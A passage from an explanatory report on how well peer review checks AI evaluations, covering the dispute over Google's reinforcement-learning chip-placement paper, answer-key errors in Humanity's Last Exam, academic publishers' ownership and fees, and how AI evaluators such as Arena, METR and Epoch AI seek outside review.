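Four years before the R1 paper, *Nature* published a company result that researchers are still arguing about. A chip's large components, such as memory blocks, are called macros, and their positions affect the chip's speed, power use and amount of wiring. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described a reinforcement-learning method for placing macros. They wrote that in under six hours it produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They also reported better results than two older methods, RePlAce (an academic program) and simulated annealing, which repeatedly makes random changes to a layout and accepts changes for the worse less and less often.

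Google's method puts the macros on a grid one at a time. Other software then positions the smaller components and calculates a score from estimates of wiring length, density and congestion, which the method learns to minimize. This score substitutes for a full check of the finished layout, which takes much longer.

Google released code for the method in January 2022, seven months after publication. A group led from the University of California San Diego tried to repeat the work and posted its results in February 2023. The current version of that study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), explains that the group had to reconstruct the parts of the method that place the smaller components and score the layout, which Google had supplied only as compiled code, without readable source code. In the group's first tests, simulated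 annealing and human experts did better than Google's method.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the San Diego group had not tested the method described in the *Nature* paper. Google had pre-trained its model on 20 other chip blocks before running it on the test blocks. The San Diego group skipped this step, which they compared to testing a Go program that had not been trained on any games of Go. They also objected that the group had used too little computing power, stopped the training too early and tested on older chip technology. They added that even this weakened version beat RePlAce.

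Cheng and colleagues then ran new tests designed to meet these objections.

| Objection | First test | Updated test |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | None | Google's own pre-trained model, plus pre-training by the group |
| Too little computing (Google used 512 data-collection processes and 16 graphics processors) | 26 processes, 8 graphics processors | 256 processes, 8 graphics processors |
| Training stopped early | 200 rounds | 400 rounds, with repeat runs when training failed |
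| Older chip technology | 45 and 12 nanometres | 7 nanometres added |

The group still used half of Google's computing power. It defends this by citing Google's documentation, which indicates that adding data-collection processes makes training faster but not better. The group also trained the model on the one test chip that Google has made public, and got a lower cost score than Google's published run. That is good evidence that it was using the software properly.

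The updated study compares the methods on three chip designs, each in three technologies. Cheng and colleagues report that simulated annealing needed less wiring than Google's pre-trained model in seven of the nine tests and had a lower cost-function value in six. Human experts beat the model in five of six tests on the two larger designs. On one of these, the model used about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with 896 for simulated annealing. Google's model did better on some measures, and in several tests its layouts came closer to their speed targets than those from simulated annealing.

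The pre-trained model also had a lower cost than the same method trained from scratch in at least seven of the nine tests. Goldie and colleagues were therefore right that leaving out pre-training put their method at a disadvantage, but restoring it didn't change the group's overall conclusion.

The two sides now agree that Google's method gains little from starting with a rough layout made by commercial software. The San Diego group had first found that the method needed up to 10% less wiring when it started from such a layout, which suggested that the software was partly responsible for the method's results. Goldie and colleagues repeated the comparison on one of Google's chip blocks and found that removing the rough layout did no harm. The San Diego group also found little difference in its updated tests, which used a different chip technology and newer code.

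Goldie and colleagues and the San Diego group still disagree about comparisons with commercial software. A placement tool from the company Cadence needed the least wiring in eight of the nine tests. Goldie and colleagues had called such comparisons unfair, because the tool came out years after their method and might have built on it. The San Diego group therefore tried three versions of the tool on one design. The 2019 version, which is older than the *Nature* paper, needed about 13% less wiring than Google's pre-trained model, although its layout missed the speed targets by more.

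Goldie and colleagues report a contrary result from a blind comparison inside Google in May 2020, in which their method beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4 with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1 with 4 ties. They say the software licences forbid them to publish a comparison that names the products. Outsiders also can't rerun the comparison, because they have no access to most of Google's chip blocks.

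The San Diego group also tested whether the score that Google's method minimises predicts the quality of the finished chip. It ranked 30 layouts with low scores by that score and by the results of the full check. On a scale from 0 (unrelated rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), the agreement was 0.40 for wiring, 0.32 for power and below 0.1 for speed. This is a problem of construct validity, since a layout can have a low score without producing a faster chip. Goldie and colleagues had rejected the group's earlier study of this question as flawed. The new study covers a single design and only layouts that were already good, which makes any agreement harder to see.

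According to Goldie and colleagues, *Nature* attached an editor's note to the published paper in September 2023 saying it was investigating the dispute, and began a second round of peer review. When the review ended in April 2024, the journal told them that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum with more about the methods. The San Diego group could not test Google's pre-trained model until Google released it in August 2024.

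The argument continued in *Communications of the ACM*, where the chip-design researcher Igor Markov published a critical analysis in November 2024. Markov drew on the San Diego study and on an unpublished study from inside Google, which also found that simulated annealing performed better. Goldie and colleagues reply that a Google committee had rejected the unpublished study because its data did not support its conclusions. They object that Markov didn't disclose that he had co-written it or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. They deny his suggestions of misconduct and point out that *Nature*'s investigation upheld their paper. Most people in this dispute have a stake in it. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own method, and Andrew Kahng, the San Diego study's senior author, helped to create RePlAce.

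Two rounds of peer review could not settle the dispute, mainly because the referees could not get the evidence they needed. The claim that Google's method is better depends on the older methods having had a fair chance, and a referee can't tell from a paper how well simulated annealing might have done if someone else had run it. Between the two studies, the San Diego group improved its own version of simulated annealing and lowered the value of the cost function by up to 26% on one design, using a quarter of the processors, a difference large enough that it could decide a comparison between methods.

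The two sides also mean different things by a successful test. Goldie and colleagues point out that Google's engineers adopted 10, 15 and then 25 of the method's layouts in three successive generations of its AI chips. They consider the public code sufficient to reproduce the paper, and say that another team at Google repeated its results before the code's release. This is good evidence that the method is useful to Google, which has little reason to put poor layouts into its own products. Cheng and colleagues want to know whether the method beats older ones on designs that anyone can test. They wrote in November 2025 that the original data and code were still not fully available. Their evidence is stronger on the public designs, but nobody outside Google can say how simulated annealing would do on Google's own chips.

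### Humanity's Last Exam

Outsiders could read the questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, so private data can't explain its errors. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and the company Scale AI released the benchmark in January 2025, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was made. *Nature* published the paper on January 29, 2026, as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions* (2026). The benchmark's 2,500 questions came from nearly 1,000 experts and cover subjects from mathematics to ancient languages. One asks how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports (University of Sydney, 2026).

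The benchmark's makers wanted questions that AI could not answer, so they first gave each proposed question to leading models, kept those the models got wrong, and sent these to human reviewers in two rounds. This filter also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes the 760 questions that the models solve and keeps 190 good ones. It also keeps almost all of the 50 bad ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of bad questions rises from 5% to about 21%, and the human reviewers have to find them.

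The human reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, noticed errors when it tried its agents on the chemistry and biology questions. It then used human experts and AI to check the answers against published research, and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading. It released the questions that passed as a smaller set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

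FutureHouse had an interest in the outcome, since its own agents were losing marks on these questions. But the benchmark's makers also found a serious problem. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, records that by September 2025 they had revised their preprint in light of the audit and run their own check, which found an error rate of 18%. FutureHouse also counted misleading answers, which may partly explain its higher figure of 29%. If 18% to 29% of the answers are wrong, a model that got every question right would score only about 71% to 82%.

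The makers had not presented the first release as final. A month after the launch, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results* announced a bug bounty for people who reported major errors. The bounty and FutureHouse's audit came before the *Nature* paper, so the journal's readers could have known that the questions needed more work.

The questions in Humanity's Last Exam still needed review after publication. In February 2026 a team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, published *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged each question and answer, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. Two other teams of experts then independently proposed repairs for the faulty questions, and Alibaba's own experts decided which to accept.

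| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as published | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

Some of the uncertain questions may be good, so it would be wrong to conclude that three-quarters of the benchmark is faulty. The team put a question in the uncertain group when experts disagreed or when nobody on the project knew enough to decide. It attempted repairs only in mathematics, the natural sciences, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can more easily agree on an answer.

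Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the original and revised benchmarks. Average accuracy was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised versions, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up roughly 18% to 33% of the total, which covers the same range as the estimates from the makers and FutureHouse.

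A weakness of Alibaba's audit is that its team used answers from AI models to flag suspicious questions and sometimes to suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces the risk of bias, but if they leaned towards the models' answers when unsure, the revised answer key would inflate the models' scores. The team released its records of what it changed and why, so others can check the repairs.

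Peer review worked best on DeepSeek's paper, where the referees mostly wanted information that the company already had or could easily produce. Google also had information that outsiders wanted, but much of it was private chip designs, and someone else had to run the experiments needed to judge whether the comparison was fair. For Humanity's Last Exam, the referees could not have found out which answers were wrong by questioning the makers, who did not know either.

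## Journal ownership, unpaid reviewers and access costs

The papers on DeepSeek-R1, Google's chip-design method and Humanity's Last Exam all appeared in *Nature*, which belongs to the publisher Springer Nature. BC Partners, a private-equity firm, owns more than a quarter of Springer Nature. Private-equity firms buy companies with their clients' money and usually loans, and aim to sell them at a profit some years later.

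Critics of journal publishing object to this kind of ownership, to publishers' reliance on unpaid reviewers, and to the price of reading and publishing papers. Their complaints are mostly accurate, but few AI evaluations go through the journals they criticise. This weakens any argument from these complaints that published AI evaluations deserve less trust, or that an organisation that tests AI models has good reason to avoid peer review.

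### Who owns the largest publishers

*The Drain of Scientific Publishing* (Beigel, Brockington and colleagues, 2025) identifies Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and Taylor & Francis as the four dominant publishers. A private-equity firm has a large stake in only one of them, although critics sometimes say that private equity owns the journals.

| Publisher | Owner | Where the shares trade |
|---|---|---|
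| Elsevier | RELX | London, Amsterdam and New York |
| Springer Nature | Holtzbrinck (50.6%), BC Partners (about 29%), other investors (about 21%) | Frankfurt |
| Wiley | Its own shareholders | New York |
| Taylor & Francis | Informa | London |

Private equity played a much larger part in Springer Nature's past. In January 2003 the private-equity firms Candover and Cinven completed their €600 million purchase of Kluwer Academic Publishers, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Completion of sale of Kluwer Academic Publishers* (2003). Later that year they bought a second academic publisher, BertelsmannSpringer, for €1.05 billion. Cinven announced that the firms would merge the two publishers into the second-largest publisher in science, technology and medicine. The merged company took the name Springer Science+Business Media.

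Candover and Cinven agreed in late 2009 to sell Springer to the Swedish firm EQT and GIC, which invests for the government of Singapore. EQT (2013) then announced a sale to BC Partners for about €3.3 billion. That was twice what Candover and Cinven had paid for the two original companies, although Springer had since bought other businesses.

Until 2015, *Nature* belonged to Holtzbrinck, a German media group, which then combined most of its science and education publishing with Springer to form Springer Nature. Holtzbrinck and BC Partners' *Holtzbrinck Publishing Group and BC Partners announce agreement to merge* (2015) gave the new group's expected turnover as about €1.5 billion. Holtzbrinck took 53% of Springer Nature and BC Partners kept 47%. After two failed attempts to list the company, in 2018 and 2020, its shares began trading in October 2024.

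BC Partners has been selling Springer Nature shares since then. It held just under a third of the shares before it sold another 3.4% of the company in November 2026, according to trend's *Aktionär von Springer Nature stockt Aktienplatzierung auf* (2026).

People who buy Springer Nature's shares on the stock market have little say in running it. A separate company manages the publisher, and Holtzbrinck and BC Partners owned all of that company at the time of the 2025 annual report. According to the report's *Corporate Governance* chapter, ordinary shareholders cannot vote for the board that appoints the executives. Two of the board's eight members worked for BC Partners.

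Holtzbrinck is taking over Springer Nature. In July 2026, Germany's competition authority cleared it to take sole control (Bundeskartellamt, *Holtzbrinck can take over Springer Nature*, 2026), and in August the Polish authority approved its takeover of the managing company (UOKiK, *Decyzja nr DKK-180/2026*, 2026). In late November, *trend* still described the reorganisation as planned.

Beigel and colleagues had urged competition authorities to intervene against the large publishers. The German competition authority agreed that a few large publishers dominate the market for English-language academic work, but it approved Holtzbrinck's takeover, mainly because several major competitors would remain. It was judging whether the deal would reduce competition, and Holtzbrinck already owned half of the company.

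Private equity can't be the main cause of high profits in publishing, because Elsevier, which belongs to a listed company, has higher profit margins than Springer Nature. Shareholders in listed companies want profits too. If the private equity firm BC Partners sold its remaining shares in Springer Nature, the publisher would probably keep making money in the same way.

### Unpaid reviewers

Springer Nature works with more than a million peer reviewers and about 180,000 editors, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Publishers rarely pay reviewers. Beigel and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewers worldwide spent more than 130 million hours on peer review in 2020.

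In *A billion-dollar donation* (2021), Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe estimated the value of reviewers' time by allowing about six hours for each review and valuing the hours at academic salaries. The year's reviewing by people in the United States came to more than $1.5 billion, in China to more than $600 million, and in Britain to nearly $400 million, for a total of about $2.5 billion. The four largest publishers made over $14 billion in profits from 2019 to 2024, or about $2.3 billion a year, so paying reviewers at full salary would make a large difference to the industry. The four would owe only part of the total, since reviewers also work for smaller publishers and non-profit societies.

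Many unpaid reviewers have university salaries and count reviewing as part of the job, so their employers pay for it indirectly. The complaint is therefore less about exploited individuals than about universities, which supply free labour to companies and then buy back the results. Reviewers without a permanent post have a stronger personal grievance.

In 2024, four academics sued six publishers and their trade association, STM, under US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to fix prices. According to Higher Ed Dive, they alleged that the publishers had conspired to set the price of peer review at $0, to stop authors from submitting a paper to more than one journal at a time, and to limit how academics shared their work.

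Their main evidence was a set of ethical principles that the trade association had adopted. The publishers denied wrongdoing and told the court that the "plain purpose" of these practices was to establish ethical guidelines, according to Reuters' *Academic publishers defeat lawsuit over 'peer review' pay, other restrictions* (2026) and a longer version of the same report. The rule on single submissions is easy to justify because it prevents several sets of reviewers from reading the same paper at once, but that does not explain why reviewers should work unpaid.

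Judge Hector Gonzalez dismissed the case on January 30, 2026, and wrote that it relied on "a series of inferential leaps". Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Suit Against Elsevier, Academic Publishers Dismissed* (2026) adds that the academics also failed to establish personal jurisdiction, the court's authority over the defendants. The judge refused to let them amend their complaint, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that defended the publisher Wolters Kluwer. The trade association STM welcomed the ruling in its *Statement on dismissal of Uddin v. Elsevier BV (E.D.N.Y.)* (2026) and said its members would keep serving researchers and "the integrity of the scholarly record".

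The academics appealed, and in June 2026 the American Antitrust Institute (2026) filed a brief supporting them. The judge had treated the ethical principles as non-binding guidelines. The institute argued that publishers had to accept them to join the association, and that the judge had ignored the publishers' written policies and other evidence of enforcement. The dispute is over whether the publishers made an illegal agreement, so a win for the academics would not show that unpaid reviewers do worse work.

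Some journals have tried paying reviewers. From 2023 to 2024, *Critical Care Medicine* offered reviewers $250 in some periods and nothing in others. With the offer, 53% of invited reviewers agreed to review, compared with 48% without it. The paid reviews arrived about a day sooner and were no better in quality. *Biology Open*, a journal from a non-profit publisher, paid a group of reviewers £220 per review and reached its first decisions in under five working days on average, compared with more than a month under its usual system. Those reviewers had agreed in advance to work quickly, so payment may not fully explain the faster decisions.

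In these trials, paying reviewers made reviews faster but not better. But both journals are in medicine and biology, and they paid for the usual work of reading a paper and commenting on it. A benchmark reviewer paid to spend two days checking answers and rerunning code might well catch errors that reading does not reveal.

Paying reviewers would also cost more per published paper than the fee for a single review, because journals would pay for several reviews of each submission, including those they reject. A journal that paid $250 for each of three reviews per submission and accepted one submission in four would spend $3,000 on reviewers for every paper it published. A publisher with high profits could absorb some of this, but it could also raise its prices.

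### Profits and article charges

Those prices are already high. Beigel and colleagues calculate that the four largest publishers earned over $7.1 billion from journals in 2024. Their profit margins stayed above 30% for the preceding five years, and Elsevier's above 37%.

Springer Nature and RELX are very profitable, but their reported margins depend on which parts of the business and which costs are included. Springer Nature's *Very strong business performance delivered in 2025. Continued growth expected in 2026* (2026) reports that the research division made an adjusted operating profit of €486.4 million on revenue of €1,517.2 million, a margin of 32%. The margin for the whole company, including its schoolbooks and health business, was 28%, or 23% with the costs that "adjusted" profit leaves out. The 33.9% margin for 2024 in van der Kolk's *How Publishers Extract Money, Labor, and Data from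 Universities* (2026) covers all of RELX, which also sells legal and risk information.

Universities provide much of the money. Van der Kolk estimates that Dutch universities alone pay commercial publishers €50 million to €60 million a year. Universities used to pay mainly through subscriptions, but many now also pay article processing charges, which are fees that authors or their institutions pay to make a journal article free to read. Beigel and colleagues cite an estimate that the top publishers collected close to $9 billion from these charges between 2019 and 2023.

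In 2021, *Nature* introduced a €9,500 charge for making an article free to read, and by 2025 the price was $12,690. Authors can avoid the charge by publishing for subscribers only. It pays for readers' access and should not affect the decision to accept a paper.

Publishing an article seems to cost far less than that. Walled Culture's *New studies confirm today's academic publishing system is a terrible deal* (2026) quotes a 2021 estimate by Grossmann and Brembs of about $400 for a typical article and about $1,000 at the upper end. It also describes a University of Sydney Business School study that put the cost of producing a social science article at about $70,000, nearly all of it for work done before publication. The $70,000 figure shows how little of the total the publisher contributes, but it can't be used to judge whether a particular fee is fair, because somebody would have to pay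 for the research whoever published it.

Publishers of selective journals reply that they also have to pay for handling the papers they reject. If a journal accepts one submission in twelve and spends $1,000 on each submission, it has to recover $12,000 from each paper it publishes, which is close to *Nature*'s charge. But editors reject many papers without sending them to reviewers, and those cost less. *Nature* also employs full-time editors, while many journals rely on academics who edit in their spare time.

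In a comment on van der Kolk's article, Gunther Eysenbach, who founded the medical publisher JMIR, argues that publishers also get papers indexed, preserve them, and handle corrections and retractions. These services matter for AI evaluations. *Nature* could reopen its review of Google's chip-design paper, but the large machine-learning conferences have no comparable system for corrections.

A lawsuit in Massachusetts accuses the four publishers of fraud over their article charges. Retraction Watch's *Federal lawsuit accuses four major publishers of extorting article processing charges* describes the case, which became public on July 30, 2026. Juan Pablo Alperin, who studies academic publishing at Simon Fraser University in Canada, filed the suit under the False Claims Act. The act lets a private person sue on behalf of the US government and keep part of any money recovered.

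Alperin alleges that the publishers charged up to ten times what it cost to process an article, knowing that research institutions would pass the bills on to the government through their grants. According to the complaint, the real cost is $200 to $1,000. Alperin also accuses the publishers of discussing with each other how to hide free ways of meeting the government's public access rules, so that institutions would keep paying. Alperin claims to have learned of this as a member of an association of open-access publishers, but has yet to prove the allegations.

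Lawyers disagree about how unusual the case is. Choate's *Whistleblower Seeks FCA Recovery Against Scientific Publishers* (2026) calls the suit's legal theories novel because the publishers are accused of causing other institutions to submit false claims, not of submitting any themselves. Renée Brooker, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, told Retraction Watch that many successful cases against drug companies have worked this way. Brooker also said the government's decision not to join the suit "says nothing at all about the merits of the case".

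Wiley and Elsevier declined to comment to Retraction Watch, Springer Nature said it could not comment immediately, and Informa did not respond. The critics' evidence comes from a small group of people. Stefanie Haustein, a plaintiff until shortly before the case became public, led the research behind the $9 billion estimate and is one of Beigel's co-authors. The lawsuit and the research therefore should not count as independent confirmations, though this overlap doesn't make the estimate wrong.

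### From publishers' profits to AI test scores

The argument for trusting published AI evaluations less is that they depend on peer review, which publishers weaken when they seek profit by publishing more papers or by building their journals' prestige.

Publishers profit from volume because each additional paper brings in another fee when its author pays an article charge. Springer Nature launched 39 journals in the first half of 2026, and its article output rose by about 13% while the market grew by about 8%, according to the company's *Strong H1 performance led by momentum in Research. 2026 outlook updated* (2026).

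But submissions to some AI conferences, such as AAAI, have grown even faster, and the organisations that run those conferences have no shareholders. Researchers need publications to get jobs and grants, whoever runs the journal or conference. Beigel and colleagues recognise this, writing that publishers' commercial interest in publishing more papers has fitted well with competition among researchers.

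Prestige gives publishers a different incentive. A journal can charge $12,690 only if authors badly want to appear in it, and they want to because it rejects most of its submissions. *Nature* therefore has a commercial reason to keep its review demanding, but also to favour papers that will attract attention, as one about a famous company's AI model certainly will. The referees made good requests of DeepSeek, but *Nature* was recommending its own publisher's product when its editorial urged other AI companies to submit their models for review.

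The same publisher can run both kinds of business. Beigel and colleagues describe "cascade" policies, under which a publisher steers papers rejected by one of its journals to another of its journals. Springer Nature publishes both *Nature* and the Discover series, which Beigel and colleagues list among the brands that grew by soliciting papers for special issues. The effect of profit on review probably differs more between *Nature* and a Discover journal than between Springer Nature and Elsevier.

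The best evidence that profit weakens review comes from high-volume journals. Wiley bought the publisher Hindawi in 2021 and then had to retract thousands of papers from Hindawi's journals. Many of those papers came from paper mills, businesses that produce fake research for sale. Wiley dropped the Hindawi name. Beigel and colleagues also point to editorial boards that have resigned over commercial interference. They find that some brands take almost the same time to handle papers across hundreds of journals in unrelated fields, which suggests that managers rather than academic editors set the pace.

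Hindawi's collapse also cost Wiley a good deal of money, so a publisher has some financial reason to keep bad papers out. But it earns the income from extra papers immediately, while a scandal may come years later or never.

The argument needs a comparison between commercial publishers and similar non-profit ones, which none of this evidence provides. In 2014 Springer withdrew 16 computer-generated nonsense conference papers, and the IEEE, a non-profit engineering society, removed more than 100. In AI, the inconsistent decisions at NeurIPS and the missing statistics that Bean and colleagues found in benchmark papers both came from conferences, not commercial journals. Review therefore has serious weaknesses even without a profit motive, though profit may make it worse.

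The argument fails most clearly at the next step, because most AI evaluations do not depend on commercial journals. Companies usually announce their results without peer review. Researchers who submit a benchmark for review mostly send it to conferences such as NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, or to those of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Non-profit organisations run all of these and put the accepted papers online for free. Authors usually also post a free copy on arXiv, often months earlier.

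The complaint about access is weak for AI benchmark results. A paywall can weaken trust by stopping readers from checking a paper, but anyone can read the SWE-bench paper or an OpenAI announcement. Readers usually lack the log of each run, the number of attempts, or the training data, and a free journal would not necessarily provide them. Publishing at a conference also normally requires at least one author to pay for registration, and travel can cost more than many journals' article charges.

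AI conferences don't pay their reviewers either, so anyone who distrusts *Nature* for using unpaid referees should distrust NeurIPS for the same reason. There is a moral difference, because no shareholder profits from the free work at NeurIPS and many reviewers are authors who need their own papers reviewed. But the organiser's charitable status doesn't make an unpaid reviewer more likely to check a benchmark's answer key.

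Non-profit conferences also have interests at stake, because AI companies sponsor them, employ many of their reviewers and write many of their papers. For benchmark scores, these ties matter more than Holtzbrinck's stake in Springer Nature, since a publisher gains little when one model outscores another, while the model's developer gains a great deal. Journal ownership does not seem to have suppressed criticism of the R1 paper, since another Springer Nature journal published the critical commentary on it.

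The argument applies best to *Nature*'s three AI papers, because a commercial journal reviewed them. Even for these papers, weak review should only reduce the extra trust that readers give a paper for having passed. Suppose half of all submitted papers are sound, and reviewers accept 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the others. Two-thirds of the accepted papers are then sound. If commercial pressure makes reviewers careless and they accept 60% of the unsound papers instead of 40%, the share of sound papers falls to 57%, which is still higher than the 50% among unreviewed papers.

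Poor peer review usually makes a reviewed score closer in reliability to an unreviewed one, but it gives no reason to prefer the score in a press release. Acceptance would count against a paper only if reviewers preferred unsound work. A journal that selected only for surprising results might come close to that, because surprising results are more often wrong.

### Review without a commercial publisher

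Machine-learning researchers have built alternatives to commercial journals. In 2001, Kluwer Academic owned *Machine Learning*, one of the field's main journals, and charged universities about $1,000 a year for it. That October, 40 members of the journal's editorial board resigned in an open letter. They objected that its price and restrictions kept papers from people who could have used them, and they supported the new *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

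The new journal put its papers online for free, charged authors nothing and let them keep their copyright. It still had editors and peer reviewers, many of them the same people as before. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber estimated in 2012 that it cost about $10 per article to run. His estimate leaves out the volunteers' work, which is a large omission, and the journal's host university also supplied some services. Even so, the figure shows that careful review does not require a large publisher.

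When the editors resigned, Kluwer Academic belonged to Wolters Kluwer, a listed company. The private equity firms Candover and Cinven completed their purchase of it more than a year later, so private equity had nothing to do with the prices the editors were protesting against. *Machine Learning* later passed to Springer with the rest of Kluwer Academic, and Springer Nature still publishes it.

A similar protest began in 2018, when Springer Nature announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal. More than 3,000 researchers signed a statement organised by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, pledging not to submit papers to the journal, review for it or edit it. They pointed to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and free conference proceedings, and saw no place in their field for journals that charged readers or authors.

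The journal began publishing in January 2019 despite the boycott and still appears. The boycotters kept their own system anyway, and conferences have remained the main place for machine-learning research. Researchers in other fields have since left commercial journals as well. Van der Kolk describes how the editors of *NeuroImage* walked out of Elsevier and took their reputation to a non-profit publisher.

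Conferences also need software to assign papers and collect reviews. Many use OpenReview, a non-profit platform that began at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. ICLR has used it since 2013 and publishes its anonymous reviews, along with the authors' replies, even for papers it rejects. Readers can therefore see whether anyone questioned a benchmark's answer key and how its authors responded. This openness also made Baumann and colleagues' study of AI-written reviews possible.

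Commercial journals can adopt the same practice. Since June 2025, *Nature* has published the referees' reports for all newly submitted papers that it accepts, but not for those it rejects. In November 2025, an error in OpenReview's software exposed the names of anonymous reviewers, including those at ICLR.

arXiv provides free access but not peer review. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started it in 1991 on a computer at Los Alamos, when it received about ten papers a month. It now receives about 24,000 and holds more than three million. Volunteer moderators check that a paper is on a suitable topic and looks like genuine research, but they do not judge whether its results are right. Since October 2025 its computer science section has also required survey and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first, because it was receiving so many. Benchmark papers with new results don't face that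 requirement.

On July 1, 2026, arXiv left Cornell University and became an independent non-profit. Its leaders wanted more funding and autonomy and had no plans to change its mission, according to *Physics Today* (2026). Some donors had been uneasy about sending money through Cornell, as *Science* (2026) reported. The preprint servers for biology and medicine, bioRxiv and medRxiv, had moved to their own non-profit the year before for similar reasons. Cornell and the Simons Foundation, a charity that funds research, set up arXiv's new organisation and appointed its first board. arXiv still needs donors, so it is not fully independent of its funders.

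### Whether the critique excuses an evaluator

An evaluator, an organisation that measures AI models it did not build, might object to publishing in a commercial journal because of the fees or because it would be giving free work to a profitable company. These are good reasons to choose another form of outside review, and several alternatives cost nothing.

The critics want to keep peer review. Beigel and colleagues want universities and funders to take publishing back from commercial companies, with academics in charge of standards. The researchers who boycotted *Nature Machine Intelligence* went on reviewing each other's papers elsewhere. An evaluator that cited these critics to justify having no outside review would be misusing their argument.

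Delay is a more serious objection, because a score can be out of date before a journal or conference accepts the paper. Beigel and colleagues and van der Kolk both recommend "publish, review, curate", which reduces this problem. Authors first put an article online, and the organisers then invite reviews and publish those too. An evaluator could release a score on the day a model comes out and add the reviews a month later. Readers would have to remember that the first version had not been reviewed, and the evaluator would have to correct it prominently if the reviewers found a mistake.

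*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a free journal connected with the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, takes submissions all year and publishes its reviews on OpenReview. Its reviewers mainly judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims, and the work does not have to be new or important. These criteria suit a paper on evaluation methods better than those of a prestigious journal, because a careful description of a harness is useful even if it contains nothing surprising. An evaluator could submit its method once and then apply it to many models without waiting for a review of each new score. The review could find a flaw that affected every score, though it would not catch a mistake in a later run.

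An evaluator that dislikes unpaid reviewing can also hire outside experts to examine its work. Paid experts have some reason to please the organisation that hires them. To limit this, the evaluator could agree in advance to publish their full report, whatever they find.

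## Whether AI evaluators submit their methods to outside review

An evaluator can get outside review without hiring experts, by submitting a paper about its method to a conference or publishing enough code and questions for outsiders to find its mistakes. Six organisations supply many of the scores people use instead of AI companies' own figures, and they differ widely in how much outside review they invite.

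Artificial Analysis has tested more than 500 models and combines results from several benchmarks into one number, its Intelligence Index. Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by the votes of visitors, who write a prompt and compare two anonymous answers. Scale AI, which sells training data, ranks models on its SEAL leaderboards. Vals AI tests models on legal, financial and other professional work. Epoch AI runs other people's benchmarks and has built some of its own. METR estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, and now also assesses risks inside AI companies.

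| Evaluator | Legal form | Who pays | Published method | Peer-reviewed paper | Released code | Released questions | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Company | Subscribers, AI companies that buy private tests, investors | Yes | No record found | Its agent harness | Part of some tests | No record found |
| Arena | Company | AI companies, investors | Yes | Chatbot Arena (ICML 2024) | Ranking code | Samples of prompts and votes | A critical audit in 2025 |
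| Scale AI | Company, 49% owned by Meta | Buyers of training data and other services, investors | For each leaderboard | Humanity's Last Exam (*Nature*, 2026) | For some tests | Some tests | Audits of Humanity's Last Exam |
| Vals AI | Company | Customers for its evaluations, investors | Yes | Preprint on its finance test | Finance harness | Samples | Not known |
| Epoch AI | Non-profit | Donors, and clients such as OpenAI | Yes | Preprint on FrontierMath | Some | A few FrontierMath samples | Not known |
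| METR | Non-profit | Donors, a small EU contract | Yes | RE-Bench (ICML 2025), time horizons (NeurIPS 2025) | Analysis code and some tasks | Some tasks | Outside re-analysis of its data |

### Reviewed papers and unreviewed services

Arena, Scale AI and METR have each had a paper about at least one of their tests accepted by a journal or a leading conference. As with SWE-bench, acceptance does not cover later scores or changes the organisation has since made to the test.

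Arena has changed the most. When ICML accepted the Chatbot Arena paper in 2024, the site was a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founders turned it into a company in April 2025, according to Zhang's *LMArena*, a profile from the investment firm Contrary. By then it had added separate rankings for web development and for models that search the internet. Neither existed when the ICML reviewers read the paper, so citing it doesn't show that the newer rankings were peer reviewed.

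METR published its paper on time horizons in March 2025, and NeurIPS accepted it later that year. In January 2026 METR added more tasks and switched the software it uses to run them. The peer review is still evidence for the basic method, which is to time people on each task and then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, but it is weaker evidence that a newly added task works properly.

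Scale AI helped make Humanity's Last Exam, which *Nature*'s referees reviewed, but Scale's leaderboards also use other tests, some with questions that nobody outside the company has seen. Epoch AI's researchers have also published in peer-reviewed venues, for example on whether AI developers will run out of text to train on, but the review of that paper is not evidence of how well Epoch AI runs a benchmark.

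Artificial Analysis's index includes benchmarks that other people made and reviewers have already accepted, but Artificial Analysis chooses the weights. Suppose model A scores 90 on a knowledge test and 60 on an agent test, while model B scores 70 and 75. A leads by 75 to 72.5 if the tests have equal weights, but B leads by 73.3 to 70 if the agent test counts double. The ranking can depend on the weights even when both tests are excellent, so an outside reviewer of the index would need to ask what purpose the weights serve.

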